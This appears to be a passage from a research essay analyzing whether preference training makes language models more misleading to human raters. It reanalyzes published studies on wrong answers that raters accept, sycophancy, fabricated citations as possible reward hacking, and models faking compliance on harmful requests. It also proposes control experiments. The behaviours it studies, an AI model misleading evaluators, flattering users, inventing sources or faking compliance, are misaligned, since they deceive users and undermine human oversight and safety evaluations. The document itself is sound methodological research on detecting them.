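How much of a rise in approval comes from better answers depends on how well raters can tell right from wrong, and on hard tasks that part can be tiny. In the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, raters approved roughly 55% of the supervised-only model's right answers and 41% of its wrong ones, by a calculation set out below. At those rates, ten extra points of accuracy would raise approval by only 1.4 points, and the 23-point gain in accuracy that Chandna and colleagues obtained with the full story would raise it by about three. Researchers who tracked only approval would barely notice an improvement of that size, and could easily mistake a modest gain in persuasiveness for a much larger gain in accuracy.

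### Leniency and loss of discrimination

If approval rises while correctness stays flat, the raters have changed how they respond to correct outputs, incorrect outputs or both. They may have become more lenient toward everything the model writes, perhaps because its prose became more polished, or they may have become worse at telling its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. The false positive rate rises in either case, so that rate alone doesn't show which happened.

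Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly to study radar operators, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of how right it seems, and that the rater approves it if the impression passes some threshold. Impressions vary from one output to the next, but right outputs usually seem more right than wrong ones. If the impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, then

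$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The distance between the two curves is $d'$ ("d-prime"), which is zero when raters approve right and wrong outputs equally often. The criterion $c$ gives the position of the threshold, and a lower value means a more lenient rater.

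Some made-up figures, for a model that is right half the time, show how different the two kinds of change are.

| | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Overall approval | Raters' error rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 31% | 50% | 31% | 1.0 |
| After, if raters are more lenient | 84% | 50% | 67% | 33% | 1.0 |
| After, if raters can't discriminate | 67% | 67% | 67% | 50% | 0 |

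Approval rises by 17 points in both versions of the outcome. In the lenient version, the false positive rate rises by 19 points even though raters distinguish correct from incorrect outputs exactly as well as before.

Rater leniency and a reduced ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones both produce more misleading outputs, but they call for different remedies. Stricter instructions could reverse leniency, since lenient raters still have the information they need to judge correctness. They would not restore a lost ability to discriminate, because raters would reject more correct outputs along with the incorrect ones.

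### What the reported rates imply

Wen and colleagues reported two rates besides approval. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudge, whether by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. The false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong.

| Experiment | Evaluation error | False positive rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | up 6.0 points |
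| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | up 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points | up 14.3 points |

The formal definitions of both rates contain a misprint. They compare correctness with the training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, but the surrounding text plainly refers to human judgment, $R^{\text{human}}$. As printed, a false positive in the programming task would be a program that passes the two easiest tests but fails the full set, regardless of how people judged it. The paper states elsewhere that its main results use only real people, so the definitions should use $R^{\text{human}}$.

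The paper's text doesn't give the true positive rate, but the other figures determine it once $p$ is fixed. Raters make errors by rejecting right outputs and by approving wrong ones:

$$\text{error} = p\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

For the task-specific experiment, we assume $p$ is 0.5 both before and after RLHF. A model that mostly guesses between two choices would score about that. Before RLHF, the error rate of 42.9% and the false positive rate of 41.0% then give a true positive rate of $1 - (0.858 - 0.410) = 55.2\%$. After RLHF, the same calculation gives $1 - (1.170 - 0.651) = 48.1\%$. It also works for the Chatbot Arena experiment, because the model's accuracy there stayed close to 50%.

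| Assuming half of outputs are correct | TPR | FPR | $d'$ | $c$ | Implied approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward, before | 55% | 41% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 48.1% |
| Task-specific reward, after | 48% | 65% | −0.44 | −0.17 | 56.6% |
| Chatbot Arena reward, before | 65% | 47% | 0.47 | −0.15 | 55.9% |
| Chatbot Arena reward, after | 74% | 70% | 0.11 | −0.58 | 72.0% |

With the task-specific reward, most of the change is that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They approved more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, which leniency alone can't produce. With the Chatbot Arena reward, raters became clearly more lenient and also lost most of their already limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

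For programming, $p$ is instead about 0.35, the share of problems the supervised-only model solved. When most outputs are wrong, leniency by itself increases errors. If raters had only become more lenient, approving 14.3 points more of both correct and incorrect programs, their error rate would have risen by $(0.65 - 0.35) \times 14.3 = 4.3$ points, but it rose by 14.4. For any starting false positive rate between 20% and 40%, the reported changes imply that $d'$ fell by about 0.7, so the programming raters also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

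The negative $d'$ in the task-specific experiment is odd. It means that raters did worse than chance, approving wrong answers more often than right ones even with the passage on the screen. An argument that sounds equally good for any answer could reduce discrimination to zero, but it shouldn't push it below zero.

Chance may explain some of this, given only 250 questions. The questions may also contribute, because a model's right and wrong answers come from different questions. If the model picks whichever choice sounds more plausible without the story, its wrong answers will cluster on questions where the wrong choice sounds better, and hurried raters also go wrong on those questions. An experimenter could remove this overlap by having each model argue for both choices on every question and showing each rater one of the two arguments at random. Right and wrong outputs would then come from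 the same questions, and $d'$ would measure the effect of the arguments.

### Why the figures do not quite add up

The table implies that approval rose by 8.5 points with the task-specific reward, but Wen and colleagues reported 6.0. Their sampling is the most likely explanation. They drew 200 questions, balanced between those both models got right and those both got wrong, and another 50 that only one model got right. They then reweighted correctness, approval and error to represent the full range of questions. They don't mention reweighting the false positive rate, which covers only the questions both models got wrong. The calculation above therefore combined a rate from about 100 selected questions with an error rate meant to represent the full range.

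The reweighted figures can be used alone. If $p$ stays constant, adding and subtracting the formulas for approval and error gives

$$\Delta\text{FPR} = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}}{2(1-p)}, \qquad \Delta\text{TPR} = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}}{2p}$$

For the task-specific reward, this puts the rise in the false positive rate at 21.6 points across all wrong outputs, compared with 24.1 on the both-wrong questions. A difference of that size would account for the whole gap. Two other explanations are possible but require stronger assumptions. Accuracy could have been constant at 55%, or it could have risen by about eight points, though such a rise is hard to reconcile with the finding that correctness barely increased.

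The other two experiments have larger gaps, and they point in opposite directions.

| Experiment | Implied approval gain | Reported approval gain | FPR rise, both wrong | FPR rise, all wrong outputs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 8.5 | 6.0 | 24.1 | 21.6 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 16.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 16.8 |
| Programming | 9.4 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 22.1 |

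So the published false positive rates probably overstate the rise across all wrong outputs in the reading experiments and understate it in programming. These estimates are rough because they depend on $p$ and assume that the 50 questions on which the models differed in correctness are representative of all such questions in the dataset. If the models differed on 40% of questions, each of those 50 would count about two and a half times as much as each of the other 200.

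Raters' ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones still falls after these adjustments. Applying the reweighted changes to the starting rates in the earlier table gives a final $d'$ of −0.43 with the task-specific reward and 0.10 with the Chatbot Arena reward, almost the same as before. In programming, $d'$ falls by about 0.6 instead of 0.7. When half the outputs are correct, $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - 2 \times \text{error}$, so the error rate determines the gap between the true and false positive rates. The evidence that raters became worse judges therefore comes mainly from the error rates, and much less from the false positive rates that the paper reports in its abstract.

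### Questions that both models get wrong

Wen and colleagues restricted the false positive rate to questions that both models answered incorrectly, so that a model would not look more misleading merely because it had corrected its obvious mistakes. On the reading task, which has only two choices, this restriction also ensures that both models picked the same wrong answer, so raters are comparing two arguments for the same false claim.

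But whether a question belongs to this subset depends partly on what training did to the model. Selecting cases by something the treatment affects can bias a comparison even when assignment was random. In medical trials, for instance, researchers can't measure the quality of life of patients who have died. If a drug keeps some very sick patients alive, comparing the survivors in the two arms will make the drug look worse than it is, because the treated survivors include very sick people who would have died without it.

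In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution called principal stratification. It groups cases by what would happen to them under each treatment. Patients who would survive with or without the drug form one group, and the treatment can't change who belongs to it. Comparing outcomes within the group therefore gives a causal effect for those patients.

This scheme sorts questions into four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, training corrected a wrong answer, or training made a right answer wrong. The questions that both models get wrong form a legitimate group in Frangakis and Rubin's sense. An experimenter can identify a question's group by putting it to both models, whereas medical researchers have to infer a patient's group because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

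The comparison is therefore sound, but it is narrower than the headline suggests. It measures how much more convincing the answers became on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It leaves out questions the model got right before training and wrong afterward, where training may have done the most harm.

| Group | Questions | Misleading outputs before | Misleading outputs after |
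|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 14 | 21 |

On the both-wrong questions, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%. Across all questions, the number of misleading outputs rises from 17 to 29, and five of the twelve extra outputs come from outside the both-wrong subset. A study should report both results because users encounter all the wrong answers, not only the persistent ones.

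The subset also depends on which two models are compared. A third model trained on a different reward would correct errors on different questions, leaving a different set that both models get wrong. If it corrected most of the errors on easy questions, its remaining errors would be harder to spot, and its false positive rate would not be comparable with the original model's. An experiment with several arms should use the questions that every arm gets wrong, and it needs enough questions to make that set usefully large.

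Random variation in the outputs makes the groups even less distinct. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so one wrong answer from each model doesn't establish that either is unable to answer it. Sampling several answers per question would show how often each model fails on it, and the experimenter could then compare questions with similar failure rates.

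Chandna and colleagues found that the supervised-only model answers "B" 88.5% of the time, which affects the subset of questions that both models get wrong. If the RLHF model also settles on "B", the subset is roughly the questions whose correct answer is "A". When the order of the choices is random, that is close to a random half of the dataset, so the selection does little harm. If RLHF instead pushes the model toward "A", as happened in some of the reruns, the two models will rarely choose the same letter. They would then both be wrong on only about 6% of questions, all of them ones where the supervised-only model answered "A", and this small, unusual set might not represent the rest. A table of how often the original models gave each pair of letters would show which case applies.

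Incorrect programs can differ in how many tests they fail. In one pair of failed programs that Wen and colleagues printed, the supervised-only model's program passed 58.1% of the full test set and the RLHF model's passed 32.6%. In another pair, the rates were 34.2% and 44.7%. A program that fails one test in 34 is harder to fault than one that fails most of them, so approving it is a more forgivable mistake. Comparing approval among programs that pass a similar share of the tests would show how much of the rise in approval comes from programs that are closer to correct. The printed examples suggest that this doesn't explain the whole rise, because raters were fooled even by an RLHF program that passed far fewer tests than the supervised-only model's program.

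### A correctness label worth trusting

Every rate in this analysis depends on knowing which outputs are right. If some outputs carry the label "wrong" by mistake, raters who approve them will appear to have been misled. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs with that label are in fact right, the measured false positive rate becomes

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{FPR} + \varepsilon\,\text{TPR}$$

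If the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 30%, a mislabeling rate of 10% raises the measured false positive rate to 34%. The same mistakes before and after training would mostly cancel out of the comparison. They become a serious problem when training changes how often they occur, as might happen if a model learns to write correct programs in a form that the tests reject.

Both labels in the disputed study are fairly good by this standard, but the reading label covers only the choice of answer. A model that picks the right answer and supports it with an invented quotation counts as correct, although a user who relied on the quotation would be misled. A rater who rejected the answer because the quotation was fake would count as wrong. Separately checking each claim in the argument against the passage would catch these cases.

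### Blinding, pay and effort

Raters must not know which model wrote an output, or their expectations may influence their verdicts. Wen and colleagues hid the source, but a rater who sees many outputs could still learn to recognize each model's style. This would distort the results only if the rater also believed one style was more reliable. Asking raters at the end to guess the source of each output would show whether they could tell the models apart.

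Wen and colleagues also compared each rater's errors on the two models to check whether a few unusually gullible raters had driven the result. The effect was common among these raters. The error rate rose for 71% of them with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90% (nine of ten) in programming. The *p*-value for the average increase was 0.003 in both reading experiments and 0.049 in programming, which with only ten people is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

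Raters did not seem to put less work into judging the RLHF model's outputs, which would have been another possible explanation. In programming, they spent 558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for the supervised-only model, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models.

The reading figure offers limited reassurance, because if everyone works until the time runs out, the time spent can't show whether one kind of output needed more. A longer or denser argument leaves less time to search the passage, so the rater would approve more errors while trying just as hard. Even the programming averages were above 90% of the ten-minute limit or right at it. Giving some raters much longer would show whether the outputs mislead raters who have time to read carefully or only those who are rushed. The study varied neither the time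 limit nor the raters' skill, and it lists differences in rater capability among its limitations.

Adjusting statistically for rater effort would be a mistake, because the outputs themselves affect effort. If tangled code leads a rater to give up reading, giving up is part of how the code misleads. Random assignment already guards against some raters being lazier than others.

Pay also shapes raters' judgments. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for an incorrect one at 75% and $1 for an incorrect one with full confidence. A programmer who thought the odds were even could expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure", so claiming full confidence always had the highest expected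 pay. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure", and they warn against interpreting the confidence levels as probabilities.

This limits what their confidence results can show. After RLHF, raters on the reading task gave wrong answers full confidence more often, while programmers mainly moved to 75%. The five confidence levels would be more useful if raters were paid in a way that rewards honest confidence. Each boundary between levels could then serve as an approval threshold, and the resulting pairs of true and false positive rates would form a curve. An experimenter could use this curve to measure discrimination without assuming that the two bell curves have equal width or having to count "unsure" as disapproval.

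### Length and format

Training on approval often changes the length and layout of answers. Whether an experimenter should remove these differences depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. If the model learned from feedback to write longer answers, and raters trust longer answers, then length is one of the ways in which feedback made the model misleading, and removing the difference in length would hide part of the effect. But to learn whether the wrong answers contain better deceptions or just more words, the experimenter needs to show raters versions that match in length.

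*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that could be adapted for this. The paper studies five features of answers (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result back to the original style. The study compared these two rewritten versions, rather than one of them and the original, so that both carried traces of the rewriting model. To apply the method to misleading outputs, researchers would take a wrong answer from each model, give both the same length and format, and ask new raters to judge them. They would have to check that every rewritten answer is still wrong, because the rewriting model may correct the error.

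### Why a reward score cannot stand in for raters

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, but a reward model's score can differ from human approval, so a rise in one does not establish a rise in the other. For each feature they studied, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers. They then compared the majority verdict with the preferences of reward models and of general language models acting as judges. On these pairs, which were designed to bring out disagreements, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases.

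The disagreement varied widely by feature. Reward models disagreed with people about 15% of the time on list formatting, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The language-model judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Across the features, the exaggerated trait correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. A model trained on such a reward could learn to write vague, technical answers that score well but that people dislike. Its reward would then rise without any rise in misleading outputs.

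Retraining the reward models on pairs that penalized the exaggerated features reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still far too high for the score to replace raters on this kind of answer.

A stand-in that agrees well with human raters on ordinary outputs may still disagree with them after training, because training favors high-scoring outputs, including those scored too high. The programming rule in the disputed study was a fair stand-in for raters, but testing the claim about people still required people to judge the final programs.

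The scores also lack a common scale. Chandna and colleagues caution that each reward model has its own arbitrary range, so readers can see that the reward rose within a run but can't compare the size of the rise between runs.

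## Comparison with base models and supervised-only models

Separate labels for correctness and approval can show that raters accept more of a model's wrong answers after training than before. An experimenter can find out which stage caused this increase by running the same evaluation on checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save during training.

Let $m_B$, $m_S$ and $m_P$ be the false positive rates of the base, supervised-only and preference-optimized models. The total change splits into two parts:

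$$m_P - m_B = (m_S - m_B) + (m_P - m_S)$$

The difference $m_S - m_B$ is the effect of the imitation data, the example answers the model learned to reproduce. The difference $m_P - m_S$ is the effect of the last stage as a whole, which includes the preference signal along with new prompts and many more updates. Comparing the base model with the final one combines the two effects. If the rates for the base, supervised and final models were 20%, 45% and 45%, the rise from base to final would be 25 points, and preference optimization would have caused none of it. If they were 20%, 10% and 45%, the rise would still be 25 points, but the last stage would have added 35.

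Wen and colleagues compared their RLHF models only with the supervised-only models they started from. This is the right comparison for their main claim, but without the base model nobody can tell how much of the persuasiveness came from the example answers. The example arguments for the reading task came from an earlier study of debate, in which debaters wrote to win over a judge. Even before receiving any reward, the supervised-only model may therefore have learned to argue persuasively for whichever answer it picked.

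The comparison also depends on the quality of the supervised-only model. The one for the reading task was poor. It chose the same answer letter most of the time and sometimes switched sides partway through an argument. Almost any further training might have made its arguments more convincing.

### Why prompt format matters for base models

A base model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions or an unrelated paragraph instead of an answer. It can therefore produce very few misleading outputs simply because it gives few answers that raters could wrongly accept.

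Experimenters can present the question in a form that a base model is likely to continue with an answer, but each form can influence that answer. Worked examples in the prompt supply a small amount of the imitation data that the comparison is supposed to exclude, and if the assistant in those examples is agreeable, the model will predict an agreeable assistant. A transcript with labeled speakers measures how the model predicts an assistant would talk, which depends on the transcripts in its training text. A base model may not have learned the special markers that chat models use to separate turns.

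Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this, because the experimenter can read off the probability of each option without the model having to write prose. The result can then depend on how the experimenter summarizes those probabilities. If a model assigns 51% probability to the answer the user favors on every question, its average probability of agreeing is 51%, which looks like indifference, but it ranks the user's answer first on 100% of the questions.

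A sensible precaution is to test every checkpoint under several formats, including some that suit base models, and to report how often each checkpoint answered at all. If a difference appears under only one format, it may reflect how well the models follow that format.

### The early dispute over sycophancy

These problems had already complicated a dispute about where sycophancy comes from. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions in which a user first stated an opinion. They varied model size and the number of RLHF steps, including zero. Models with at least about 22 billion parameters strongly favored answers that matched the user's opinion, and RLHF made little difference. Sycophancy therefore seemed to come from pretraining and to grow with model size.

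In 2023, an independent researcher ran one of the same tests on models that OpenAI offered to programmers and got very different results. The figures below are for questions about research on language processing. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%.

| OpenAI model | Training | Agreement with the user | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% | 45–51% |
| davinci | Base | 49% | 47–52% |
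| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% | 55–60% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised | 53% | 51–55% |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised, including highly rated answers | 60% | 57–63% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised, including highly rated answers | 95% | 93–96% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 93% | 90–95% |

Both small and large base models showed little or no tendency to agree with the user. The researcher later changed the end of the prompt in case its wording had suppressed the effect, but the rates for two base models moved by three points or less. Another person ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%.

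Text-davinci-002 agreed with the user most often. OpenAI trained it without reinforcement learning, using supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had given top ratings. An experimenter who used this model as a supervised-only control would conclude that preference optimization added nothing, even though human preferences had already helped select the training examples. Training on highly rated answers can't fully explain the agreement, because text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training and agreed with the user only 60% of the time.

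One proposed explanation for the conflict is that Anthropic's model with zero RLHF steps was not a base model. Anthropic had earlier described starting RLHF from a model already trained to behave as if 14 sample conversations preceded every prompt. The assistant in those conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. If Perez and colleagues started from such a model, their zero-step condition already included some training as an assistant. This remained a conjecture, but it would explain why Anthropic's largest "untrained" models behaved like the other company's trained models.

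More recent work suggests that the two sides may also have grouped together behaviors with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as its later versions did. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint.

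Deferring to a claim can be reasonable, since a claim from a reliable source is evidence about the answer. Giving up a correct answer because someone objects is harder to defend, and models do this by the supervised stage at the latest. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding that supervised-only models already show most of the final models' sycophancy. But supervised training also teaches models to hold a conversation, so a base model may fail to give way partly because it is unfamiliar with the format.

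### Fabricated citations at each stage

The fullest stage-by-stage evidence on wrong outputs that look right comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which examines invented references in three open model families. Naboulsi, the preprint's sole author, registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, split evenly among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but rarely cited works, and a third about works that don't exist. The models were OLMo 2 13B and two sizes of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1. Each family had four checkpoints: base, supervised-only, after DPO and final.

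Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. The first prompt was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, so an answer with no citations counted as free of fabrication.

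Naboulsi's main result is that fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final ones. These figures are statistical estimates for questions about obscure real works only, although the abstract presents the rise as general. The raw rates over all questions are somewhat less extreme. In the table below, the last row for each family is the number of answers with a fabrication divided by the number that cite anything.

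| | Base | Supervised-only | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 13B** | | | | |
| Answers that cite anything | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Fabrication among answers that cite | 62% | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| **Tülu 3 8B** | | | | |
| Answers that cite anything | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
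| Fabrication among answers that cite | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| **Tülu 3 70B** | | | | |
| Answers that cite anything | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| Fabrication among answers that cite | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |

The supervised stage accounts for most of the rise, adding 20 to 31 points depending on the family. DPO adds another 12 to 16, and the final stage adds almost nothing.

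DPO is the preference stage, and it accounts for 34% to 38% of the total rise in each family. The final stage of Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although Naboulsi's preprint sometimes labels it RLHF. Naboulsi's conclusion that the rise "is not a story about the final preference-optimization step" is therefore misleading about the role of preferences.

DPO's share also depends on the scale used. In Naboulsi's statistical model, supervised training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 10, and DPO multiplied them by a further 1.7. On a log-odds scale, DPO therefore contributed only about a fifth of the total increase. Neither scale is wrong, so anyone who claims that one stage "caused most" of a rise should state which scale they used.

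In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu model, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fake one after post-training as before, which suggests that these models had mainly begun to cite more often. Only the smaller Tülu model shows a clear increase in fabrication among answers with citations, and part of that increase may come from having more citations in each answer.

This calculation doesn't hold difficulty constant, because the few base-model answers that contain citations may come from different questions and prompts than the many later ones. Still, given this calculation, the low fabrication rate in base models is poor evidence of honesty. Naboulsi makes the same point and attributes the low rates partly to the base models' failure to follow the instructions.

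### Changing the prompt while the weights stay fixed

Naboulsi's strongest result comes from comparing prompts within the same checkpoints. Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate in the post-trained checkpoints from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the base checkpoints, the same request lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8%, because they mostly stopped citing. The effect of the request therefore differed by 47.8 points between the two groups:

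$$(73.7 - 34.2) - (0.8 - 9.0) \approx 47.8$$

The prompt requesting a long answer helps rule out length as the explanation. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated in about 45% of their answers to it, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints: a differently trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B. The difference between the groups shrank to 41.5 points. The post-trained checkpoints behaved much as before, but the Qwen base model differed from the other base models. It fabricated citations in 47.8% of its answers to the plain question and in 71.7% when the prompt asked for sources.

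Naboulsi could not explain this. One possible reason is that developers sometimes include instructions and example answers in pretraining data, but nobody has shown that this applies here. Whatever the reason, a release labeled "base" may not be a clean control for post-training.

The experiment shows that post-trained checkpoints supply sources when asked, whether or not the sources are real. But it groups the supervised-only checkpoints with the later ones, so it can't isolate the effect of preference optimization. It also can't distinguish a learned tendency to produce impressive references from instruction-following, which Naboulsi names as the obvious rival explanation. A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply two citations when asked for two.

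Across all twelve original checkpoints, the prompt that allowed uncertainty reduced fabrication on obscure real works from 29% to 8%, and on nonexistent works from 55% to 14%. The models could therefore have answered many of these questions honestly, unlike in the disputed reading task, where the model had to pick an answer.

### The prediction that failed

Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure real works. Naboulsi reasoned that a model would be unlikely to recall the reference but could infer that a plausible one might exist, so it would be most likely to invent one. If fabrication came only from failure to recall the work, questions about obscure works and nonexistent works should show similar patterns.

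The prediction that fabrication would rise faster for obscure works than for well-known ones did not hold. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works (interval 0.98 to 1.21). This test used twelve checkpoints, which limited its statistical power. With fifteen checkpoints the ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01), so if anything the rise was slightly slower for obscure works. Fabrication also rose more slowly on questions about nonexistent works, where it had started higher.

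This is evidence against the idea that post-training taught models to fabricate specifically when they were unlikely to be able to answer. It is weaker evidence against reward explanations in general, because a reward that favors answers with more citations without checking them would encourage fabrication on every kind of question.

Naboulsi tested a crude version of such a reward, a classifier that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format looked right. It ranked the final OLMo 2 answers above the base answers in 86% of pairs, and the DPO answers above the supervised-only ones in 65%. When both answers had the same number of citations, the DPO answers' advantage disappeared.

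An evaluator who counted sources without checking them would favor the checkpoints that fabricate more. But no human raters saw the answers, and nobody knows whether the actual preference data rewarded citation counts. The study measures a rise in wrong outputs that could mislead people, but not how many of those outputs would.

Errors in the labels probably don't explain the differences between stages, although they make the absolute rates uncertain. A language model with web search checked most of the citations. On a sample that Naboulsi labeled by hand, the checking process found 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Partway through the run, the checker began to flag a larger share of citations as fabricated. As far as the data could show, this shift was similar across training stages, so it should not have created the rise.

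Naboulsi observed models at different points along a training pipeline, but nobody changed the reward in any of them. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### A null result for strategic dishonesty

Another comparison of training stages found no effect of preference optimization on a different kind of dishonesty. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful requests and asked them to choose between refusing, complying, and faking compliance with an answer that sounded harmful but would not work.

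The researchers compared supervised-only and DPO checkpoints from the Tülu 3 and MiroThinker families. Their text refers to six checkpoints, but their table lists five pairs. Faking averaged 3.0% in the supervised-only checkpoints and 2.6% after DPO, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.44$).

The averages don't show that faking changed in opposite directions in different models. In the smallest MiroThinker model, faking rose from 0.6% to 8.0% after DPO, while in the larger Tülu model it fell from 7.2% to zero. Two of the five pairs showed no faking at either stage. With so few pairs and so little faking, the test could have detected only a very large and consistent effect.

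To measure something closer to persuasiveness, Panfilov and colleagues also explicitly told the same models to write convincing fakes and had eight automatic judges score how harmful the results looked, from 0 to 1. After DPO, the average score rose from 0.58 to 0.65 for the smaller Tülu model, stayed at 0.79 for the larger one, and fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for the largest MiroThinker model. Preference optimization did not consistently make the fakes more convincing to these judges.

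This gives some reason to doubt that preference optimization makes models better at every form of deception. It doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, whose models weren't told to deceive and whose raters were people judging whether an answer was right. A model can become more persuasive when it is wrong without becoming more likely to choose a fake answer from a list of options.

### What an earlier appearance can and cannot prove

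A habit that appears in the base or supervised-only model did not originate in preference optimization. Preference optimization may still be responsible for the habit in the final model, because it can amplify existing habits, as Shapira and colleagues describe. The size of the change between the two models therefore matters more than whether the habit was present at the start.

In Naboulsi's figures, about a third of the supervised-only models' answers already contained a fabricated citation, so DPO did not introduce the behavior. But the rate was 12 to 16 percentage points higher after DPO, and a developer concerned about fake references would want to know why.

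A rise in misleading outputs at the DPO stage also does not establish that the preference signal caused it. Released checkpoints differ in their data as well as their training method. The DPO stage may use prompts on new topics, and its answers may come from different models and follow different conventions about citing sources. Developers also choose which version to release, often by its benchmark scores. In Tülu 3, a language model supplied most of the preference labels, so even an effect clearly caused by DPO would be weak evidence about the effects of optimizing for human approval.

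A researcher who controls the training can test where an amplified habit came from. For the reading task, one supervised-only model could learn from persuasive debate arguments and another from plain explanations of the same answers. Both would then go through identical preference optimization. If misleading outputs rose much more in the model trained on debate arguments, that model would have learned the habit from those arguments, and preference optimization would have amplified it. If they rose equally in both models, the debate arguments would probably not be the cause.

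### The control of equal extra training

The preference-optimized model has also had more training than the supervised-only model, so a fair comparison needs another model that has had equally much. An experimenter can copy the supervised-only checkpoint and continue supervised training on the same prompts for the same number of updates, without telling the model which answers anyone preferred. If $m_C$ is the false positive rate of this continued model, the effect of the last stage splits again:

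$$m_P - m_S = (m_C - m_S) + (m_P - m_C)$$

Suppose raters approve 30% of the supervised-only model's wrong answers, 36% of the continued model's and 48% of the preference-optimized model's. Extra training accounts for 6 points of the 18-point rise, and preference optimization adds the other 12.

The choice of text for the extra training is important. The simplest source would be answers that the supervised-only model writes itself, but on average these would hardly change it. When a model samples answers from its own distribution $\pi$, the expected update is zero at the outset:

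$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Some random drift would remain, but the control's training would be only nominally equal.

For methods such as DPO, a better source of training text is the preference dataset. The experimenter picks one answer at random from each pair and trains the model to imitate it. The continued model then sees the same prompts and the same kinds of writing as the DPO model, without learning which answer in each pair was better. Blank and colleagues' supervised training on preferred answers was similar, but their model still learned from answers selected using the preference labels.

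Even this control can fail in either direction. If both answers in each pair came from models that had already been through preference training, imitating them would pass on some of the effects of that training to the control, and $m_P - m_C$ would be too small. Supervised training and preference optimization can also move a model by very different amounts in the same number of updates. If the continued model barely changes, $m_P - m_C$ will include the effect of simply moving further from the starting point.

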